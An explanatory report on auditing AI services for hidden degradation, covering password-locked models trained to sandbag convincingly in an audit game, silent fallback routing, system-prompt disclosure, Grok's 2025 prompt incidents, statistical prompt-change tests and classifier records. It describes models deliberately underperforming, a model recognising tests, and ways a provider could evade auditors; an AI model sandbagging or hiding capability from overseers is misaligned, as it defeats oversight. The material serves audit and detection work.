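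The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real but weaker model, and one counting question shows the effect. The question lists furniture and musical instruments, including five trombones, and asks how many instruments there are. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar put the trombones on one line, gave the chairs a numbered line as well, and answered 8. The weaker model answered 6. Someone who saw only Cedar's answer of 8 would think it was a careless mistake.

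The honest models fared worse under scrutiny. An automated transcript reader flagged one of them, Baobab, partly because its 49.9 percent accuracy was so close to 50 that it might have been chosen to look unremarkable. Another, Yew, was a copy of the small model the blue team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers added that did nothing. The team expected a large model to do better and mistook its ordinary failures for an attempt to hide its ability.

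This matters especially for silent fallback, where a provider reroutes a request to a weaker model without telling the user. The provider doesn't have to fake mistakes, because the weaker model makes them naturally. Reading the answers more closely would probably not help an auditor detect the switch.

Cruder methods are easier to catch. In an earlier practice game, the red team used a simpler method to make its locked models, instructions to underperform. With 40 person-hours and only transcripts and prompts, the blue team caught one of the two, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest models. A provider that simply told its model to do badly on some topic might well be caught the same way. An auditor who knows what the system can do also has evidence if its average performance on one topic is clearly below that level, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

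### The auditor may have nothing to compare with

The same game shows how useful a comparison is. Its rules required a locked model to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 samples. The red team could therefore demonstrate the underperformance by running 100 tasks with the password and 100 without. The blue team had no password, and the rules also stopped it from comparing a suspect model with the model it came from, because an auditor facing a single unfamiliar system couldn't do that either.

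Without a baseline, the team looked for prompts that raised a model's score, expecting a model that was holding back to improve more than an honest one. But Cedar improved less than some honest models did, and apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes helped as much as sensible ones. The team also struggled to run each combination of model, prompt and task often enough for statistical confidence, because there were so many.

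In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could train the models. It fine-tuned suspects on one correct worked example and checked whether their scores jumped, but it ran out of time before training Yew. Cedar improved sharply across several tests, and the team reversed its verdict on that model. It ended up right about two of the five models, Cedar and one honest model. It had lost confidence in its earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, the other locked model. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team didn't have time to train on those. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points.

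Training on an example doesn't give a reliable baseline, however, because it can also raise the scores of honest models. One honest model gained ten points on a science test, and the trusted reference model gained ten on a set of reasoning problems. The method also requires permission to fine-tune, which many auditors lack. Because it changes only the model's weights, it would not remove a fallback rule outside the model that a provider was using to degrade answers.

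An outside auditor who lacks an undegraded version of the system can often find a substitute. If the user's account or country triggers the degradation, she can compare answers from a second account. If a date triggers it, she may be able to use old answers. Another host may run the same weights without the suspect setting, and a neighbouring topic can serve as a control if the two were equally hard for the system before. She could also disguise the task, for instance by presenting the mathematics of a training run as a physics exercise, and see whether the answers improve. All of these methods can mislead, because hosts have faults of their own and a reworded problem may be easier. If a provider degrades a topic for everyone, at every host, from the day of release, none of these methods is likely to work well, except perhaps disguising the task.

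### The tested system may differ from the one people use

Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is a documented example. Alignment testing looks for hidden goals, deception and cooperation with misuse, among other things. In section 6.1.1 of its June system card, Anthropic wrote that this testing "focuses largely on the Mythos 5 model itself" and that changes made by its apps or external safeguards were not the focus. The card therefore has no results for Fable 5 from most of this testing. The tests in section 5 of how the model behaves as an agent cover only Mythos 5.

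Anthropic sensibly left the safeguards out of those tests because they measure the model's own behaviour, and a classifier that blocked or rerouted requests would mix its own effect into the result. The card also lists which version each test used, so a careful reader isn't misled. But a test run without the safeguards can't detect anything the safeguards do to the answers.

Anthropic did run one smaller check with the safeguards on, using about 440 automated investigations per model. Requests to Fable 5 fell back to an Opus model in more than half of the conversations. But the check concentrated on attempts at misuse and measured how well the product resisted them, not whether legitimate users got worse answers. Outside testers can also end up examining a different system from the one users get. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, examined a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5.

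An independent auditor can avoid much of this by buying and testing the public product, with every filter and prompt that customers get. But her tests may not trigger the safeguards that matter. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, ran Fable 5 through its vending-machine simulations. According to a footnote in the card, nothing in them triggered a fallback, so the results describe only the underlying model. Anthropic could tell because its system records each fallback. If a safeguard leaves no trace in the response, a tester can't tell whether her tests triggered it.

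### The provider may recognise the auditor

Routing software identifies the account that sent each request, so a provider could exempt an auditor's account from a filter, or load an adapter for every other account, and none of her tests would detect the degradation. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer that knows what the black-box tests contain can change the system's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

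No AI provider is publicly known to have deliberately shown an auditor a better system than ordinary users get, and a company caught doing so would face serious consequences. But it could happen without bad faith. Providers already run programmes that loosen safeguards for vetted customers, and an auditor who identifies herself and joins one will see a better system than an ordinary user does.

An auditor's best defence against special treatment is to test from ordinary accounts as well as a declared one. If users agree to share their questions and the answers they received, she can also see how the system responds to people the provider had no reason to treat specially. Comparing a declared account with an undeclared one is an ordinary two-arm test that needs about 290 tasks per account to detect a ten-point gap. Identity checks may prevent unnamed testing, or the terms of use may forbid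 it.

Test questions can identify an auditor even when her account doesn't. In findings Anthropic published in the card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 pairs of real deployment data and synthetic copies and asked it to pick the real data. It was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The institute was studying whether the model itself notices tests, but a provider's classifier could presumably use the same cues. Questions from real users are harder to recognize as tests, which is another reason to collect them.

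### O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues listed five limits of black-box testing. The most direct reply is *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the mathbabe blog by Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms. She rejected all five.

Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. O'Neil has the most useful answer to the problem of rare inputs. She said that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get and examines how the system treated actual people. If 0.03 percent of requests are affected, ten million logged requests would contain about 3,000 affected ones, roughly ten times what a single comparison needs. The logs also predate the audit, so they can't reflect special treatment of the auditor unless the provider alters them.

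O'Neil agreed that an outsider can't study a filter apart from the model behind it, but she didn't see this as a problem. She thought an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find out where. She replied similarly to the complaint that black-box tests offer little help with repairs, and added that an auditor who was also paid to do the repairs would have a conflict of interest.

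The last two limits are that a system might pass a test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and that black-box methods of explaining a decision are often unreliable. O'Neil answered that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, and that the reasoning doesn't matter so long as the system "consistently" (her emphasis) passes a good battery of tests.

Much of this is right, and it applies well to hidden degradation. The poor answer harms the programmer with the crashing code, whatever produced it. A regulator who could show that customers in one country got worse code than customers elsewhere would have good grounds to open an investigation without reading any system prompts. The blue team's experience also supports O'Neil's suspicion of looking inside. Its deception probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives in an honest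 model, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Her method, however, needs more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. She gets the historical data from companies that provide it or regulators who insist on having it, and an auditor who can only send queries has no such data. Casper and colleagues would count records of real use as outside-the-box access, because they are information about deployment, so her position is closer to theirs than the title of her post suggests. Google, by contrast, argued that outputs are enough. Casper and colleagues report that when it lobbied on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing.

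Historical data also works best when the auditor knows which groups to compare. O'Neil's example is a healthcare algorithm that treated Black patients badly, so an auditor can compare patients by race. A chatbot's logs contain the answers people received but not the better ones they might have received. Unless the logs also record which requests a classifier flagged, the 3,000 weakened answers are unlabelled among ten million. Comparing topics doesn't fully solve this, because people who ask about training infrastructure may ask harder questions. A commenter under the mathbabe post raised the same general worry, that differences between groups of users could confound the data.

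Her division between whether and where is harder to keep for hidden degradation than for discrimination. A discriminatory outcome can be wrong whatever caused it, but hidden degradation has to be deliberate, and an infrastructure bug can produce exactly the same answers. Output data could show that something is wrong on a topic, but it is poor evidence of whether someone at the company decided on it.

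### "May miss" rather than "cannot find"

Output tests can find hidden degradation. The blue team caught a locked model in the practice game using only transcripts and prompts. Auditors who knew the politician's name sometimes exposed the secret loyalty by simply asking. An auditor who knows the topic, has a sound baseline and tests from accounts the provider doesn't recognise can usually detect a ten-point drop with a few hundred tasks. She may then need no internal records to show that the answers are worse.

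The evidence supports the weaker claim well: output tests may miss hidden degradation. Trained auditors with weeks of time and more than black-box access missed deliberate underperformance, and none of Lamerton and Roger's output tests exposed a loyalty when the auditor couldn't name its beneficiary. How often real audits would miss real degradation is unknown. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models across both games, which they say is too few to estimate detection rates. Both experiments used small or mid-sized open models that the researchers had deliberately altered, and neither tested a commercial product with its filters and routing rules.

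The strength of a clean result from output tests therefore depends on how the tests were run. An auditor who reports no degradation may have run 300 tasks per arm on the right topic from an ordinary account, or she may have run a general benchmark on a version without the filters. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods so that others can interpret the results. For hidden degradation, that means stating the topics tested, the smallest drop the test could have detected, the baseline, and whether the provider knew who was asking. Internal records can help auditors improve most of these conditions before testing starts. For instance, a list of a filter's categories could reduce a search of 138,000 tasks to one of 580.

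## System prompts as audit evidence

A system prompt is plain text, so it is the easiest internal record to read. If a provider has instructed its model to give vague answers about a competitor's products, an auditor can learn this from one line instead of hundreds of test questions. But the auditor needs all the text the model receives, and the document a provider calls its system prompt may be only part of it.

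### What to ask for

Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows some of what a base prompt leaves out. The version dated 9 November contains a placeholder that the software replaces with the current date and time. It also names six reminders that Anthropic may send to Claude "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", including "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", but doesn't give their wording. If the programmer's crashing network code set off the cyber warning, the model would receive an instruction that she couldn't find on Anthropic's page. The prompt states that these reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions, so they presumably make it more cautious.

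Providers also give a model descriptions of the tools it can use, such as web search. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noted that Anthropic doesn't publish these descriptions, and when he asked Claude for them, it listed 23 tools. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, described another gap he found in September. Anthropic had removed a passage about ending abusive conversations from the published prompt for Fable 5.1, but the model could still recite detailed rules on the subject. The model attributed the rules to extra blocks of text that depend on which features are on. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, and Anthropic could have taught it the rules in training, so an auditor would need the assembled text to determine where they came from.

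Deployers add their own instructions to the developer's, and either company can vary its instructions by product, region or type of account, so a complete record would have several parts.

| Part of the record | What an auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Every dated version of the base prompt | Instructions that the provider has since removed |
| The template or code that assembles the text | Passages that only some requests receive, and the condition for each |
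| The wording of each conditional passage | What the model reads after a filter fires |
| Tool and feature descriptions | Limits on search, memory or file use that look like limits of the model |
| The deployer's additions | Instructions from the company that built the product |
| Variants by product, region and account | A prompt that differs for one country or customer |
| Assembled text from a sample of real requests | Errors in assembly, and passages missing from the other records |

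The auditor should choose the sample of requests herself, but she can't rely on it alone. If the software inserted a passage into 0.03 percent of requests, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 26 percent chance of including an affected request. She also needs the template to find the rare conditions under which text is inserted, so that she can ask for requests that met each one. For example, the base prompt alone might not have revealed the silent Fable 5 safeguard, which could use prompt modification.

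### What an auditor can learn by reading it

Reading a system prompt is most useful to an auditor when the instructions are explicit. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude that if a user shows signs of disordered eating, it should give no specific numbers, targets or step-by-step plans on diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. The passage doesn't require Claude to mention the restriction, so a user it misjudged could ask for a training plan and get a vague one without knowing why. For a user who is at risk, though, the vaguer answer may well be better. An auditor learns the topic, the trigger and the intended change from the passage, but would still have to judge whether the answers are worse.

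Other lines look harmless and name no topic. For example, Anthropic tells Claude that shorter replies are safer when a conversation "feels risky or off". This might have no effect on a question about cookery and a large one on a question about network security, or almost no effect on either. Nobody can tell which just by reading the line.

Comparing dated versions of a system prompt can produce leads that a single version would not. Willison keeps a public archive that marks every word Anthropic adds or deletes between versions. He has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna summarise the changes because he worries that Claude's own prompt could influence Claude's opinion of it. The two latest Opus 5 prompts contain a small example. On 30 October, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as having extra safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D". On 9 November, it described the newer Fable 5.2 as having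 them for biology and cybersecurity only. An auditor who saw both versions would know to ask whether Anthropic had dropped the restriction on AI development work or an editor had only shortened a sentence.

### Measuring what one passage does

An ablation test runs the same tasks with one component removed, to measure what that component does. If the auditor finds the line "Keep answers about network security short" in the prompt of the programmer's chatbot, she could run the same tasks with and without that line and compare the answers.

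1. She holds everything else constant: the version of the model, the effort and randomness settings, the tools, the filters and the rest of the assembled prompt.
2. Before running anything, she writes down the target topic, a control topic, the grading method and the smallest drop that would matter. Here the target could be network code and the control database code of similar difficulty.
3. She makes a copy of the prompt without the line. Ideally she makes another in which a neutral sentence of the same length replaces it, because almost any edit can shift a model's answers slightly.
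4. She runs every task with every copy, in random order, and the graders don't know which copy produced which answer.
5. She compares the change on the target topic with the change on the control topic.

Suppose the model solves 80 percent of tasks on both topics without the line. With it, the model solves 70 percent of the network tasks and 79 percent of the database tasks. The effect specific to network code is then (80 − 70) − (80 − 79), or nine percentage points. If both topics had dropped by ten points, the line would be a general economy measure and not hidden degradation.

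Comparing two drops takes more tasks than measuring one. To detect a ten-point drop on the target topic and none on the control, with the error rates used earlier, she would need about 540 tasks in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,170 in total. Running the same tasks with both copies reduces the number needed. Smaller effects take more tasks to detect. Anthropic measured a drop of about 3 percent from a brevity instruction in Claude Code, and detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent takes about 2,900 tasks in each group, even on a single topic.

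Removing one line at a time can also miss an effect. Anthropic asks for brevity in several places in the Opus 5 prompt, including a request for brief, focused responses in one section and for "reasonably concise" outputs near the end. If the auditor deletes only one of these requests, the others may keep the answers just as short, so she should also remove related lines together. She should grade the answers carefully, since a short answer isn't necessarily worse. For code, the simplest check is whether the program works.

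An outsider can sometimes run a rough ablation without the provider's help. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the published prompts apply to the web and mobile apps but not to the API, so a researcher can paste a published prompt into API requests, with and without a suspect line, and compare the responses. This measures the line's effect in combination with the published text, but not with the unpublished blocks that the app adds. An ablation also doesn't establish whether anyone intended the effect it measures.

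### The Grok incidents of 2025

Some of the best-documented prompt changes happened at xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. The changes made Grok's answers slanted or offensive rather than lower in quality, so they aren't cases of hidden degradation. But a company could use the same kind of edit to make answers worse. xAI also publicly explained how the changes came about.

In February 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok who spread the most disinformation there, and told it to print the instructions it was following. According to eWeek, these included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed the change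 after users pointed it out.

On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and for several hours the bot spread false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed the problem because the claims appeared in replies to all sorts of unrelated requests. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could review "every prompt change", according to the statement as quoted by IT-Online. Kröger and Barkett (2025) wanted an example of a biased prompt for their research in *Don't Change My View*, but could not use this one because the altered text never became public.

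Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, even though xAI was already publishing its system prompts. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to a weekend update instructing Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI removed that line the following Tuesday. It later gave a different explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said that an update to code elsewhere in the system, made at about 11 p.m. on July 7, had pulled deprecated instructions into the bot's input and stayed live for 16 hours. One of those instructions was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that text in the history of xAI's published prompts and didn't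 find it.

The clearest reason to ask for the assembled text is that the base prompt may not contain every relevant instruction. Someone reading Grok's base prompt in July could have found the "politically incorrect" line and looked no further, but the text xAI blamed came from another part of the system. Both may have contributed. With the full input, an auditor could have removed each passage in turn and measured how the output changed.

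Another problem that month apparently arose without any instruction in the prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model identified xAI as its maker and searched in order to align its answer with the company's views. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on its own analysis, and published the edit. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a prompt therefore can't conclude that the model has no bias or weakness on a topic, since training can produce either.

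The February and May changes reached the public product before anyone at xAI stopped them. Users found both quickly, but for reasons that wouldn't apply to most hidden degradation. In February, Grok printed its instructions on request. In May, it brought up South Africa in replies to people who hadn't asked about it. If the May instruction had instead made Grok's answers on South African politics a little less thorough, users would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

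### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Few companies publish their system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies that November and found that only Anthropic and xAI published them for their frontier systems. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Anthropic's archive makes comparisons easy because it has a page for each model, with dated entries where the prompt has changed. It covers the Claude website and mobile apps, but Willison notes that it leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's desktop app for office work. The omission of Claude Code is significant for auditing coding quality, because many programmers would use Claude through it.

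xAI's repository covered more kinds of product. When the Future of Life Institute checked, it held prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, for the bot on X and for a feature that explains posts. It also held text that xAI adds to API requests. xAI publishes the prompts as template files, which can show where the software inserts text as well as the fixed wording.

The repository may no longer be current, however. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party index page captured at the end of May 2026, dated the last change to about six months earlier. The page also describes the repository as "actively updated", so it isn't a very careful source. But Willison had written in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI. Because xAI updated the repository by hand, as Willison observed in July 2025, it could fall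 out of date without any intent to mislead. He recommended then that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

Neither company's archive would let an outsider rule out a separate prompt for particular accounts or countries, because a provider could publish an accurate base prompt and keep the variant private. Outsiders also have to take the company's word that the published text is the text in use.

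### Checking that the disclosed prompt is in use

The simplest check is to get the product to print its prompt and compare the result with the disclosed one. Under the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, signatories supply their system prompts in a report on each model. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes assessing these reports partly by checking whether a disclosed prompt is largely inconsistent with versions that third parties have extracted.

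Extracting a system prompt can lead to false suspicion or false confirmation. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, refused to show its prompt. Willison initially took this as a retreat from openness, then added that the cause might be a display bug. He also considered that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web and repeated it. An auditor should turn search off first, because a model that can search may return the document she is trying to verify, and she may mistake it for confirmation.

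A distinctive passage in a published prompt can also be checked against the product's behaviour. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample conversation in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The model recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the parent's request to the real product and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. This is good evidence that the passage, or something very close to it, was in use for his account that day. The test couldn't show whether Anthropic had left other passages out of the published prompt.

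### A statistical test for a changed prompt

Levin and colleagues developed a more general method in 2025, called Prompt Detective, to find out whether someone else's product uses a known prompt. Kröger and Barkett describe the procedure. The tester writes n questions and collects k answers to each from the product. She collects another k answers to each from a reference model running the known prompt. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. She averages the lists for the product into μ₁ and those for the reference into μ₂, and calculates their cosine similarity:

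s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

The closer s is to 1, the more alike the two averages are. But answers vary by chance, so she needs to know how low s could fall if the prompts were identical. For each question, she pools the 2k answers, shuffles them, deals them into two new groups of k and recalculates s. Shuffling within each question gives both groups the same mix of subjects. She repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles where s is at or below the value she observed. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles come out that low, p is 0.012. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so she concludes that the prompts differ. If p is above the threshold, she has insufficient evidence of a difference, but this doesn't prove that the prompts match.

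The test an auditor would use to check a disclosed prompt is too sensitive. Kröger and Barkett note that Levin and colleagues detected differences caused by mere typing errors in a prompt. Suppose an auditor compares the Claude app with the same model running Anthropic's published prompt through the API. Either the missing tool descriptions or a different effort setting could produce a positive result. That result would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic had first given her the complete assembled text and the settings.

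Kröger and Barkett adapted the test to look for ideological steering over time. Their version doesn't require a known prompt, because it compares a product's answers with a batch of its own earlier ones. They simulated the passage of time by collecting a first batch under a neutral prompt and a second under either a biased prompt or, as a control, the same neutral one. GPT-4o wrote general questions for each experiment. In one experiment, the biased prompts assigned the model a religious belief. In another, they assigned it a belief in a conspiracy theory and instructed it not to mention that belief, and the questions were about general politics rather than the theory. For the third, they added a conservative Christian outlook to the prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4.

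| Bias added | Model | Biased prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
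| Christian outlook in a real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Overall, the test caught 444 of 454 biased prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 controls. The conspiracy result is impressive because nobody asked the models about the theories. The Grok result is less impressive because all 37 detections involve the same edited prompt. The controls were also easier than real life, since they used an identical prompt both times. Real providers constantly make innocent edits, and the test would flag many of them because it can't distinguish a change of ideology from a change of formatting. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this and suggest following up an alarm by testing the model's political positions.

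They tested only system prompt changes, on a small number of topics, and did not try to detect lower quality. An embedding captures roughly what an answer is about and how it reads. A program with one wrong line would have nearly the same embedding as the correct program, so the test might miss the kind of answer that would hurt the programmer most. An auditor could measure quality directly by keeping the shuffling procedure and replacing the similarity with the difference in average graded scores. She would still detect only change over time, so she would miss any degradation present from the first day.

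Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5 percent level would raise about 18 a year on each topic even if nothing had changed. A dated prompt history helps the auditor tell these from real changes. If the provider recorded an edit on the day of an alarm, she can run an ablation on that edit. Otherwise, she can repeat the test with fresh answers and, if the shift persists, ask what else changed that day.

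## Filters, classifiers and routing rules as audit evidence

A provider can weaken answers without changing the system prompt. Suppose an auditor has read every line of the prompt behind the programmer's chatbot and run an ablation test on each suspicious one. If a classifier sends half of all questions about network code to an older model, she won't find that rule in the prompt, because it is in the routing software. She needs the provider's records of its filters to find it.

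### What a filter record should hold

The record needs a dated entry for every version of every filter.

| Field | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Category and its written definition | What the provider meant to catch |
| Classifier version, and the text it reads | Whether files, search results or the model's own output can set it off |
| Threshold | The score at which the filter acts |
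| Action, for each product | Whether the software blocks the request, falls back to another model, rewrites the prompt, attaches an adapter or lowers the reasoning effort |
| Notice, for each product | Whether the user or developer can tell |
| Exempted accounts | Who gets the system without the filter, possibly including the auditor |
| Trigger counts by topic, product and date | How often the filter acts, and on whom |

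An auditor can learn little from a category's name without its definition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may search source code, but not compiled programs, for vulnerabilities. A list of category names would include "cybersecurity" for both models, even though the change could affect someone who pastes in source code, as the programmer did.

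The auditor also needs to know what text a filter reads, because a harmless question can lead to a flag later in the task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes tests on biological data analysis. On most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case among these refusals, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40 percent of such cases, it had opened a file of raw biological data. An auditor who submitted the same questions without the data files might see far fewer refusals.

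A system may switch models for reasons unrelated to the content of a request. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese blog post on whether Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.8, cites the documentation of Claude Code. The tool can move to a backup model when the first one is overloaded, unavailable or returning certain errors, and it has a separate fallback for flagged content. The log should include the reason for each switch, or an auditor may mistake a switch caused by overload for one caused by a content policy.

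### Why the action matters most

Two filters could have the same category, classifier and threshold, yet one blocks the request with a message while the other secretly degrades the answer by lowering the reasoning effort and returning a normal-looking reply. Fable 5's original silent safeguard and the visible fallback that replaced it could have differed only in the action and notice fields. An auditor with little time should therefore sort the record by action and start with filters that change an answer without a notice.

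An auditor should check each product separately. The same Fable 5 flag leads to an announced fallback in Anthropic's apps and a block in the API. Anthropic's June system card lists a third response for "some Claude interfaces", which it doesn't name. These fall back automatically, with no way to change this, and record the switch as an event in the session.

Once the auditor knows what action the filter takes, she can ask the provider to disable it and rerun a few hundred flagged requests. Since the filter acted on every request in that sample, questions that the classifier missed can't dilute the comparison.

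An auditor can learn little from how often a filter triggers without also knowing what it does when triggered. The blogger thezvi argued that a visible fallback would do less harm than the silent safeguard even if it triggered ten times as often. At worst, users would get Opus 4.8 and know it, whereas a silent rule makes many more people suspicious of answers it didn't affect. Nobody has measured this effect, but it fits the reports of safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

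### How many flagged requests are innocent

Filters for rare subjects mostly catch innocent requests, even when the classifier is very accurate. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests in a month and 20,000 of them belong to a forbidden category. Its classifier catches 90 percent of those, or 18,000. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,980,000, or 99,980. The filter therefore acts on about 118,000 requests, about 85 percent of which are innocent.

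The provider may decide that 2,000 missed cases are too many and lower the threshold. Suppose the classifier then catches 95 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest.

| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Innocent requests flagged | 99,980 | 499,900 |
| All flagged requests | 117,980 | 518,900 |
| Innocent share of flagged requests | 85% | 96% |

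The provider catches 1,000 more real cases and flags about 400,000 more innocent requests. If the filter blocks requests openly, complaints should rise sharply. If it silently weakens answers, outsiders have almost no evidence of the change. Someone who sent 1,000 random requests would trigger the filter on average about once before the change and five times after it, and the affected answers would not be marked.

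An auditor couldn't tell the size of the change from the settings either. She might see that the threshold went from 0.9 to 0.8, but the effect depends on how many requests score between those numbers. The trigger log shows the jump from 118,000 to 519,000 and the date it began. It doesn't show which flags were mistakes, so she would have to read a random sample of them. A sample of 400 would let her estimate the share of innocent requests to within about four percentage points.

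Counts by topic matter because a filter's mistakes cluster around subjects that resemble the forbidden one. If questions about networking made up 1 percent of traffic but half of the 99,980 false flags, the filter would act on about 5 percent of harmless networking questions, fifty times the average rate. The auditor should have someone sort the requests into topics without using the filter's own labels. Otherwise a harmless debugging question will be counted under "cybersecurity", and the filter will seem to be working.

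Fable 5 users may have experienced such a shift when the model returned in July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the new cybersecurity classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. On Mercor's software engineering test, Fable 5's score fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve debugging a system from its monitoring data, where the score fell from 69.67 to 50.33 percent. The score on tasks that involve connecting software together fell by only two points, and the score on a separate test of professional office work barely changed, from 43.6 to 43.3 percent. Mercor's explanation is plausible, and the classifier's trigger log for the debugging tasks could confirm it.

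### What evaluators found under Fable 5's visible fallback

The launch of Fable 5 in June showed how much even a filter announced by the provider can distort a measurement. Testers had to decide whether to count answers from Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, counted fallback answers towards the score. It recorded fallback on about 8 percent of tasks across its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions, while Anthropic stated that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved any. The rate was 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2 percent on a test of ordinary professional work. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis instead reported that fallback models had written about 4 percent of the output tokens. Sessions, tasks and tokens are different units, so these figures can't show whether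 the filters became looser. A filter record should state which of these units it uses.

Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. Fable 5's rank on that benchmark fell from second to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38 percent of the GPQA questions under the Fable 5 name. According to Vals AI's page on Fable 5, the fallback to Opus 4.8 mainly affected four benchmarks.

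The same thing happened in September with Fable 5.1, which had Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the scores and the number of tasks involved.

| Model and benchmark | Score with fallback | Score with fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
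| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two percentages correspond to about 60 tasks solved in total and 28 solved by Fable 5.1 alone. Fable 5.1 therefore solved about 42 percent of the 67 tasks it handled alone, compared with about 32 of 195, or 16 percent, when a fallback model was involved. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the filter reduced performance.

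Average scores can hide this kind of loss because they weight each topic by its share of the test. If a topic makes up 1 percent of the tasks and its score falls by 40 points, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points, which looks like noise. A provider could report an accurate average and still conceal a collapse on one subject. Auditors should ask for the score on each topic and the number of tasks each filter acted on.

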